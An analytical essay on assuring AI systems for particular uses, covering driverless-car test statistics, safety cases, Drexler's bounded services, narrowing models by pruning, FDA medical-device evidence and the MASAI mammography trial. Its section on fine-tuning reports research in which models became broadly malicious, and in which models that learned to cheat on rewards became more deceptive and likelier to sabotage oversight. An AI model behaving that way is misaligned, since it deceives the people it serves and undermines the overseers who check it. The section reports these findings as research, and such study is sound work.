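The number of test images can give a false impression of certainty, because the thousands of images show only three figures. There were also few driving tests. In 26 runs with cubes, cones and other objects, SMIRK never braked by mistake. Even if those runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would have ruled out only a rate of mistaken braking above about 11%.

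If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a fatal crash, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per mile.

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker would need about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a fatal crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were safer than human drivers.

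The maker also has to assume that the car and the roads stay the same throughout. After a major software update, the old miles count only if the engineers can argue that the update didn't make the car more dangerous. Crash rates from large fleets help, but a maker can't measure them until the cars are on the road.

If a car has a fallback, engineers can test the main system and the fallback separately. Suppose an emergency system stops the car whenever the main system is about to cause a fatal crash, so that a death requires both to fail. If the main system needs rescuing at most once in 10,000 miles, and the emergency system fails in at most one in 10,000 rescues, there will be at most one fatal crash in 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the human rate. By the same rule, 30,000 miles without a rescue would support the first figure at 95% confidence, and 30,000 successful rescues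 would support the second. The engineers could then be at least 90% confident that both figures hold.

This takes far less testing than driving 275 million miles, especially since engineers can stage rescues on a test track or in a simulator. But the staged rescues have to resemble the situations in which the main system fails. If fog blinds both systems, 30,000 rescues in clear weather are no evidence of how well rescues work in fog. Correlated failures matter here as much as they do for two programs that check the same scans.

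Engineers of industrial machinery face the same gap. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that the strictest level in the usual safety standards allows a safety function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Learned classifiers typically make a mistake once in every 10 to 1,000 classifications. A classifier would therefore need to become at least ten times more reliable, and often far more, to meet the standard by itself.

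When a learned component isn't reliable enough alone, a simple independent check can make up the difference. If a classifier fails once in 100 uses and the check misses one in 1,000 of those failures, both fail once in 100,000 uses. Hawkins and colleagues therefore let engineers set an easier requirement for the learned component when components without machine learning provide a backup. SMIRK's check is also a neural network, trained on the same images as the detector, so it gives a weaker reason for relaxing the requirement.

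A fallback also needs a safe state for the system to switch to. If IDx-DR returns no result, the clinic sends the patient to a specialist. A delivery robot can usually stop safely. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown at the wrong moment can be a dangerous failure, so the fallback needs its own hazard analysis.

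### Keeping the argument true

A safety case describes a system at one moment, so Kapusta and colleagues require assurance work to continue after release, including new checks at regular intervals or when something important changes. For the parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add a program that uses the current light and weather to recalculate how much confidence to place in the car's detector.

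Updates are a problem when the owner of a system doesn't control all of it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. After such a change, the owner's safety case still describes the earlier version of the system.

### The case for assuring the use

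In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the strongest argument for local assurance that I know of. They think people should be working on the safe use of AI instead of trying to build "safe AI".

Engineers start with what a system is for, which lets them identify the harms it might cause and estimate how bad and how likely each is. From those estimates they can work out how dependable the system has to be. They can't do this for a model considered apart from any use, because the same mistake can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another.

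The engineers then treat the AI part as an untrusted black box. Since nobody knows exactly how it works, they surround it with checks rather than try to show that it is trustworthy. They prefer to build these checks in conventional software, which they understand, and they design the whole system so that no single failure causes an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulation to take the same approach and focus on the deployed system and its application.

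I find this persuasive for systems like IDx-DR. A general test of image-recognition software would never reveal that the operator needs four hours of training or that the camera must be a particular model. People who know the clinic are much better placed to find such hazards than a regulator responsible for all AI.

The argument is weaker where the check needs AI too. Conventional software can easily confirm that a delivery route respects a lorry's weight limit, but not that a camera has found every pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and recommend a checker that differs from the main system and is demonstrably more reliable. The evidence that agents built on the same model fail together suggests that buyers should ask exactly how the checker differs from the main system.

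The argument also depends on drawing the system's boundary in the right place. Bloomfield and Rushby, who advocate assuring each use, warn that AI systems may become so embedded in their social context that the boundary is wider than engineers expected. They therefore don't claim that hazards will always stay inside the boundary the makers drew, and they connect this problem with accidents that arise from complexity and close coupling rather than from one broken part.

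Safety cases can partly extend across that boundary. Adler and Klaes describe modular safety cases, in which each supplier states the assumptions its component depends on, much like the contracts in the previous section. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, its supplier has to assume that their clothes don't hide that heat. Once the supplier states this, the factory can make a rule about clothing.

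The SMIRK team designed its program for a car with other driver-assistance systems, such as one that detects large animals, but left for future work the question of how those systems would affect the safety argument. A carmaker could answer that question for its own cars because it controls all the systems in them, but it would have much more trouble answering it for other makers' cars.

### Do safety cases make people overconfident?

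Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and miss evidence that it isn't. Buhl and colleagues list her among several critics who think safety cases can create a false sense of assurance.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The review is strong evidence against safety cases written only as paperwork, and some evidence in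 favour of doing them properly.

SMIRK's case contains a small example too. The requirements state that in 99% of five-image sequences, the program must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. In the results, the team instead applied a threshold of 97%. With the check switched on, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, so SMIRK met the 97% threshold but not the 99% one. The team reported the requirement as met. This may be only a slip in a long document, but it is in the direction Leveson would predict. An outsider can find it in a few minutes because the team published both numbers.

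Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making doubt part of the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask anyone writing an assurance case to identify counterevidence and "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) proposes judging a case by its remaining doubts as well as its positive support. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) sets out four tests: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the case survives challenge, and what risks remain.

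For SMIRK, one defeater would be "the check may reject people whose clothes are unlike those in the training images". The team could test many kinds of clothing to answer it, narrow the domain, or record the doubt for whoever decides whether to release the program. Any of these would be better than just leaving the problem in a table.

The method works only if somebody thinks of the doubt, and the system's own makers may not be the best people to do it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports two workshops held to look for defeaters, with people from the British defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany. This seems a sensible precaution, though a company under pressure to release a product may be reluctant to invite its harshest critics.

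Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and nobody can run the same industry twice, once with safety cases and once without.

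## Whether a general model can be confined to one domain

Many newer single-purpose products are more like the hospital's appointment assistant than IDx-DR, because they contain a general language model that its supplier trained on a huge range of text. The company selling the product adds instructions about the job, filters on inputs and outputs, and a short list of tools the model may use.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent AI systems in any one field are now general systems. Developers who want a model for a single field typically fine-tune a general one, which means training it further on examples from that field. There are exceptions, and the observation does not establish how many products in medicine or finance contain a fine-tuned general model. Where a product does, engineers have to show both that the model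 does its job and that the limits on it will hold.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with wide-ranging goals. People want AI to do particular things, such as drive a car or prove a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. He expected developers to build more and more AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. Some would develop new services, and together the services would eventually be able to do anything a general agent could.

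His argument for confinement starts with the premise that a system can't use facts that were absent from both its training and its inputs, unless it can infer them. Inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. In a chain of services, too, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. A developer can therefore put bounds on a system without understanding how it works inside.

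This is also the basic case for filtering training data. A company that kept all legal text out of a medical model's training would have good reason to expect the model to give poor legal advice. But Drexler's condition covers use as well as training, and a user who pastes a statute into the conversation supplies some of the missing text.

He also expected competition to keep systems focused. Developers want a system to do its task well at low cost, so they have no reason to pay for abilities that the task doesn't need. He thought that abilities far from a system's task, such as vehicle guidance in a translation system, would be "reliably absent". A system with a narrow task can still benefit from broad knowledge. A translator works better if it knows about sport, chemistry and history, but its job is still to take in one piece of text and return another.

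The point about knowledge has held up better than the point about abilities. Suppliers optimise general language models for thousands of jobs at once, so a translation service that uses one gets many abilities unrelated to translation. The original prediction still seems right for software like IDx-DR, whose makers trained it for one task.

Drexler's remaining safeguard is to have several systems propose answers to a question and others look for faults in them. A deception succeeds only if every critic goes along with it, which he considers unlikely if there are many systems with different training, different information and opposing aims, and if they keep no memory of earlier rounds.

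A company can't get that diversity by running several copies of one model. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an online comment on Drexler's work, objects that he described a modular world, whereas all copies of ChatGPT receive the same upgrades. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents built on the same language model mostly fail on the same tasks, which is a reason to take the objection seriously, though they measured ordinary failures, not collusion.

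By 2023 Drexler had accepted that a single general technology could provide many of the services he had expected from specialised systems. He still thought his framework fitted, because companies were using prompts and fine-tuning to adapt general models to particular roles. That is a fair description of the appointment assistant. Much therefore now depends on how well prompts and fine-tuning confine a model, a question Drexler did not have to settle for his 2019 argument.

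### The risks on Drexler's own list

Drexler warned that bounded services for developing AI could help somebody build a dangerous general agent, and that other bounded services could help people who already intend harm. Some would threaten jobs, privacy or military security even if nobody meant them to. Others would please the people they harm, as addictive games do. Most of these harms could come from a service that never leaves its domain, so confinement does little to prevent them.

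His last risk is that services coupled together might start to behave like an agent with goals, although nobody designed them to. He saw no sharp line between agents and other software, so he asked for research both on how to design stable, transparent systems of services and on what kinds of system are likely to develop agent-like behaviour. He expected this problem to be easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself, because the components stay the same and developers can learn which arrangements to avoid. That seems plausible when one developer arranges all the components, but it is less reassuring when several companies' services interact in a market and no company chose the arrangement.

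Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) summarises the position of Drexler, a leading advocate of bounded services. In this summary, a main task for safety researchers is to study the emergent properties of systems of services, such as which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour. Drexler therefore did not think that bounding each service would be enough.

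### Whether one service ends up with the whole problem

Ngo's own objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

Ngo used his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the company has little reason to keep them, and it might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

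Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, put the objection more sharply in 2022, in a reply to an imaginary Drexler who he warned might not represent the real one. He argued that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services lack the core of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. That is the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue the aims its developers intended.

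"Irrelevant" here means of no help in preventing the disaster Soares worries about, in which somebody builds a general system that ends the world. He doubts that people using narrow services could prevent this in time. A program that reads retinal photographs is irrelevant in that sense but still very useful to people with diabetes. His argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that simple services can be made safe. It is stronger against services that require broad understanding and products that already contain a general model.

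Drexler holds that a high level of intelligence doesn't imply broad goals. However capable a translation system is, its goal is only to translate the sentence it is given, so it has nothing to gain from acquiring money or power. The main question is whether training a general model for a bounded job also limits what it tends to do elsewhere. Researchers have since tested this, with mixed results.

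### Cutting a general model down

Developers could avoid the question by making a narrow model. They might train it on one field from the start, or remove everything unwanted from a general model. Michaud and colleagues studied the difficulties of both approaches.

The main experiment used an invented puzzle. Each input has 64 binary digits and four switches, and each switch has its own group of four digits. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 digits in the four groups combined. The 16-digit puzzle is very hard to learn directly, because someone who knows 15 of the digits can still only guess.

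The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-digit puzzle alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on a mixture that also included the four easy puzzles, and 27 learned the 16-digit puzzle within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. These networks probably learned to find the answer for each group and then combined the four answers. Only 19 out of 40 networks succeeded when they had one hidden layer instead of two, which fits this explanation because combining the answers needs an extra stage.

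So a narrow skill can require broader training. It is unclear how often this happens with real skills, and Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived. They note that developers can train a self-driving car without a vast collection of text.

The alternative is to prune a general model, which means deleting the parts that matter least to the wanted task, then usually training it further to repair the damage. This is harder when skills share neurons. When the researchers trained networks on two separate hard puzzles and pruned them to keep only one skill, a little extra training often brought back some of the other. The two skills shared neurons, and how much they overlapped varied with the random numbers each network started from.

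A penalty during training made the separation much cleaner. Let L be the network's error on the wanted puzzle, and let w_g be the list of weights attached to neuron g. The researchers trained the network to minimise

L + λ Σ_g ‖w_g‖

where ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Because of the square root, the network can often reduce the total by switching a few neurons off completely instead of shrinking all of them slightly. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is good evidence that a skill can be removed, but only from a small network trained on an invented task.

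On more realistic tasks, they compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs. Pruning consistently produced a network with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, whereas distillation and training from scratch did not. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and trained it further on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than models they had distilled or trained from scratch.

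These pruned models were small and did their narrow tasks well, but they were not necessarily confined to those tasks. The researchers did not test them on anything else, so the Python model may have kept a good deal of its other knowledge. This is more likely because deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well, after further training, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The method therefore did not identify a separate set of Python neurons, if one exists.

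Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on what a general model's intelligence consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they need into a small model. If intelligence is more like a single algorithm that does everything, it may be very hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one, which would support Soares.

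### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning is cheaper than any of this, but it can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training examples. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code.

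Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight more fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers. They gave every copy 44 test questions and counted replies that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

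Training models on wrong advice produced broad misalignment in every field tested, while training them on correct advice did not. Asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when checking training data.

To test whether the model had simply picked up a malicious style from the answers it was copying, Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, without giving it answers to copy. It wrote its own, and an automatic grader gave higher scores to wrong ones. Broad misalignment still appeared, although a score carries far less information than a written answer. The researchers concluded that the training probably draws on something the model has already learned.

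Researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and searched for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Ten of these had an especially strong effect on misalignment. They called the strongest a "toxic persona" because it is associated with text about unpleasant characters. Amplifying this feature made the original model give malicious replies, and suppressing it made such replies less common in the misaligned models.

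The bad car advice seems to have made the model act more like a bad character in general. The evidence is fairly strong because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The result also counts against the hope that a bounded training task will produce bounded behaviour. It doesn't show that the models had long-term goals of the kind Soares fears, since the test only counted bad answers to single questions.

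In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that learned the task just as well while staying better aligned. However, a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which might give developers some warning of which questions to check.

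Fine-tuning on other subjects can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, tested 17 variants of two models, one general and one specialised in code. It reports that fine-tuning on material other than code induced misalignment, as measured by the security of the programs the models wrote. A developer who adjusts a coding assistant's conversation style may therefore need to test its code again.

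There are reasons to doubt that fine-tuning usually makes models malicious. Companies that specialise models normally try to use correct examples, which did not cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also trained models on real coding tasks where the models learned to earn rewards by cheating. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which would still be harmful in a hospital.

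Correcting the problem can also take little data. Training on a further 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the measured misalignment from the insecure code. Mixing in ordinary data from the start may prevent most of it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and enthusiasm for dangerous sports, producing six models. Half of each data set was ordinary conversation. Only one of the six models showed significant broad misalignment, in 18% of its answers, give or take 8 points.

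*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, so passing tests after such a correction doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone.

Local assurance can still address much of this. The company that fine-tunes a model can test it on questions from outside its field without anyone else's permission or data, but it has to know that such tests are necessary. A safety case that examines the model only within its operating domain would miss a change that appears elsewhere, and users of a product that accepts free text will sometimes ask questions outside that domain.

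### How firmly each method holds

The methods limit different things, so a developer can use several at once.

| Method | What it limits | How firm the limit seems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and filters | What the model says in normal use | Weak. The abilities remain, and people can sometimes get round the limits. |
| Fine-tuning | What the model tends to do | Weak. Wang and colleagues reversed a broad change with 200 examples. |
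| Pruning and further training | The model's size, and perhaps its abilities | Unknown. Michaud and colleagues did not test their language models outside the narrow task. |
| Pruning after training with a penalty | The model's abilities | Strong in a small network on an invented puzzle. |
| Training on narrow data only | What the model can learn | Strong if the data really exclude the rest, but some skills may then be too hard to learn. |
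| Restricting tools and outputs | What the model can do to the outside world | Strong for actions, if the software that enforces the restriction works. |

The last method is probably the most useful for the hospital. If ordinary software rejects anything the appointment assistant returns except a free time in the calendar, the assistant can't email a patient's notes to a stranger, even if the model inside has become broadly misaligned. The hospital can be confident of this without knowing how the model works, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

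Even with its output restricted, the assistant can still choose badly. It could give the most urgent patient the last appointment of the month, so the hospital would have to test for such errors separately. The method also protects much less when the product is meant to give advice in ordinary language. A list of permitted answers would make a medical chatbot nearly useless, and without one the product depends on weaker limits or on another system that checks each reply.

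The company that sells the assistant controls its instructions, tools and outputs, but usually can't inspect the general model's original training data. A bank's chatbot and a recruiter's screening program might use the same model. The regulators for health, finance and employment could each examine one product carefully, but they would all need the same facts about the underlying model, which only its supplier would have.

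## What clinical trials and device records show

A clinical trial can show whether patients are better off with a particular software product, because it tests the software together with the people who use it. A hospital that only restricts what the software does may still not know this.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is among the best evidence that one AI system can be safe in its stated setting. Under the trial's standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the researchers tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish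 screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an analysis of the first 80,033 women found detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0 from a later analysis, an increase of 29% with AI. It also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that false alarms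 did not rise significantly.

A higher detection rate is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman whose doctors find one may have surgery she doesn't need. Software could raise the detection rate by finding more of these slow-growing cancers while still missing the dangerous ones.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of the software. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some did not show on the mammogram, but radiologists missed others that did. If the software helps detect harmful cancers, fewer should turn up between screenings. Flagging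 more harmless cancers would not lower the number.

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they ruled out any above 18%. This is good evidence that the radiologists could do much less reading without missing many more dangerous cancers, but only weak evidence that they missed fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established, because the confidence interval also includes no change.

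Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that the screening found, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Even if every extra cancer had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

The radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, after the two years of follow-up, or never. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, later screening rounds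 should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

Researchers could run this trial without knowing anything about other AI systems, which is a point in favour of local assurance. The result applies to one version of one program, used where two radiologists would otherwise read every image. A country that normally uses one radiologist per image would need its own evidence.

### What most other devices have behind them

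Few devices have anything like this. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list isn't complete. The FDA finds the devices by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

Of the listed devices, 1,553 reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. The older device may not have had a trial either, so a long series of devices can reach the market with very little testing on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical studies for about half of the devices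 at the time of approval. Most of those studies used past records, and only 2% involved randomised trials.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every device on the list up to December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and only three of those trials had a main measure that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

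There is probably more evidence than these numbers suggest. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they could easily have missed a publicly funded trial such as MASAI. They also counted accuracy as a substitute measure, and by that standard IDx-DR's trial would not qualify. If a treatment is known to work and the only question is who needs it, showing that the test is accurate may be enough. The low count is more worrying for software that changes what doctors do in ways nobody has tested.

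The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen without independent testing. It warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study which found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. More than half of US hospitals had adopted it. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, whereas flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18%. The study dates from 2021, so it is a poor guide to what Epic sells now. But a hospital that records which patients develop sepsis can test its own alarm in the same way without a central body.

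### Recalls

Recall records give some idea of how often devices go wrong after they pass review. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

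About 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall that early. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because many of the AI devices were too new to have had a later recall.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Whether the maker was listed on a stock exchange was an even stronger predictor. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too early. Another possible explanation is that big companies have more units in use, so people have more chances to notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

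A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but other differences between the devices seem to explain much of this gap. Devices that combine software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone. After the researchers allowed for such differences, devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52.

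Ren and colleagues still present missing evidence as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real. But they also adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If poor testing leads to those problems and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide part of the effect. Untested devices probably fail more often, but nobody has established by how much.

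Thirty-one devices had reports of usage problems, meaning that people did not use the device as its maker expected. Of these, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872 devices. Testing the software alone would not have found these problems, but a trial with ordinary clinic staff might have.

The study also shows that incident reports and safety notices miss many recalled devices. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of incident reports and the safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries. Half of the devices that appeared in both sources were recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The researchers want a unified surveillance system, which would be a modest central institution. It would help each regulator learn about faults that others had already seen, but the system they describe would still track devices one by one.

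### When the device changes

A trial tests one version of a program, but makers keep releasing new ones. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7 of the mammography software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

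In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read the scans to which the AI gave its top score, so an update to the AI could change which women get a second reading. The new version looks like an improvement, but it did no better on the cancers the trial was designed to count. Only further follow-up of screened women could show how the change affects them.

The FDA's review judges a device at one point in time. Makers would normally have to apply again for significant changes, which is slow for software that they expect to update often. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the alternative, called a predetermined change control plan:

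1. The maker's application describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess each of them.
2. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device.
3. The maker later makes a change, checks it against the performance requirements in the plan, and updates the label or notifies users if the plan requires it.
4. The maker doesn't need to apply again, provided that the change fits the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

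The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, Congress put them into law in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. IDx's 2018 protocol was an early version.

How well a plan works depends on the tests it includes. For example, a plan might let a maker retrain its mammography program as long as the program still detects as many cancers in a fixed set of images. A new version could pass that test but give the top score to twice as many healthy women. The clinic would then need many more second readings and might not have enough radiologists to do them. A good plan would limit this increase too, but the clinic is more likely than the maker to think of it.

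Regulators are less certain how to monitor devices after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Congress has since required the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them.

### Software that the FDA does not review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts much hospital software from FDA review, including administrative software, patient records and programs that only store or display certain data. It also exempts some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. In the chain from retinal screening to referral booking to insurance approval, the FDA probably reviews only the screening program.

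In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will generally not enforce device rules on advisory software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exclusion. According to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026), this policy does not apply to time-critical decisions, so a sepsis alarm would probably still count as a device.

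The FDA also widened its exemption for wellness products. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will pay less attention to products that measure things like blood glucose, provided they make no medical claims. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued both documents without asking for public comment. Its commissioner presented them as a way to promote AI, although neither mentions AI.

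Exempting low-risk software lets a regulator spend its time on riskier products. But the exemptions are based on each product's own purpose and claims, and software that is low-risk by itself can still matter a great deal if other systems depend on it. For example, a booking program that loses one referral in a hundred reduces the benefit of an accurate eye test.

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko. The agency published a discussion paper on such devices in August. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering assessing them in a similar way to how hospitals check a doctor's credentials. It may also accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA acknowledges in its paper that it can be hard to confine these products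 to their intended use, which is also the difficulty with building a narrow product on a general model. Closer monitoring would have to detect problems much better than existing reports do, since those reports gave no sign of trouble for half of the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues identified.

### What happens when doctors work without the software

Software that works well can still weaken its users' skills. In a colonoscopy, for example, a program marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The program can stay equally accurate for years while the doctor gets worse at finding growths without it, and tests of the program would not detect the doctor's decline.

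Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, across 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes this fall of six percentage points as a "roughly 20% drop", relative to the earlier rate.

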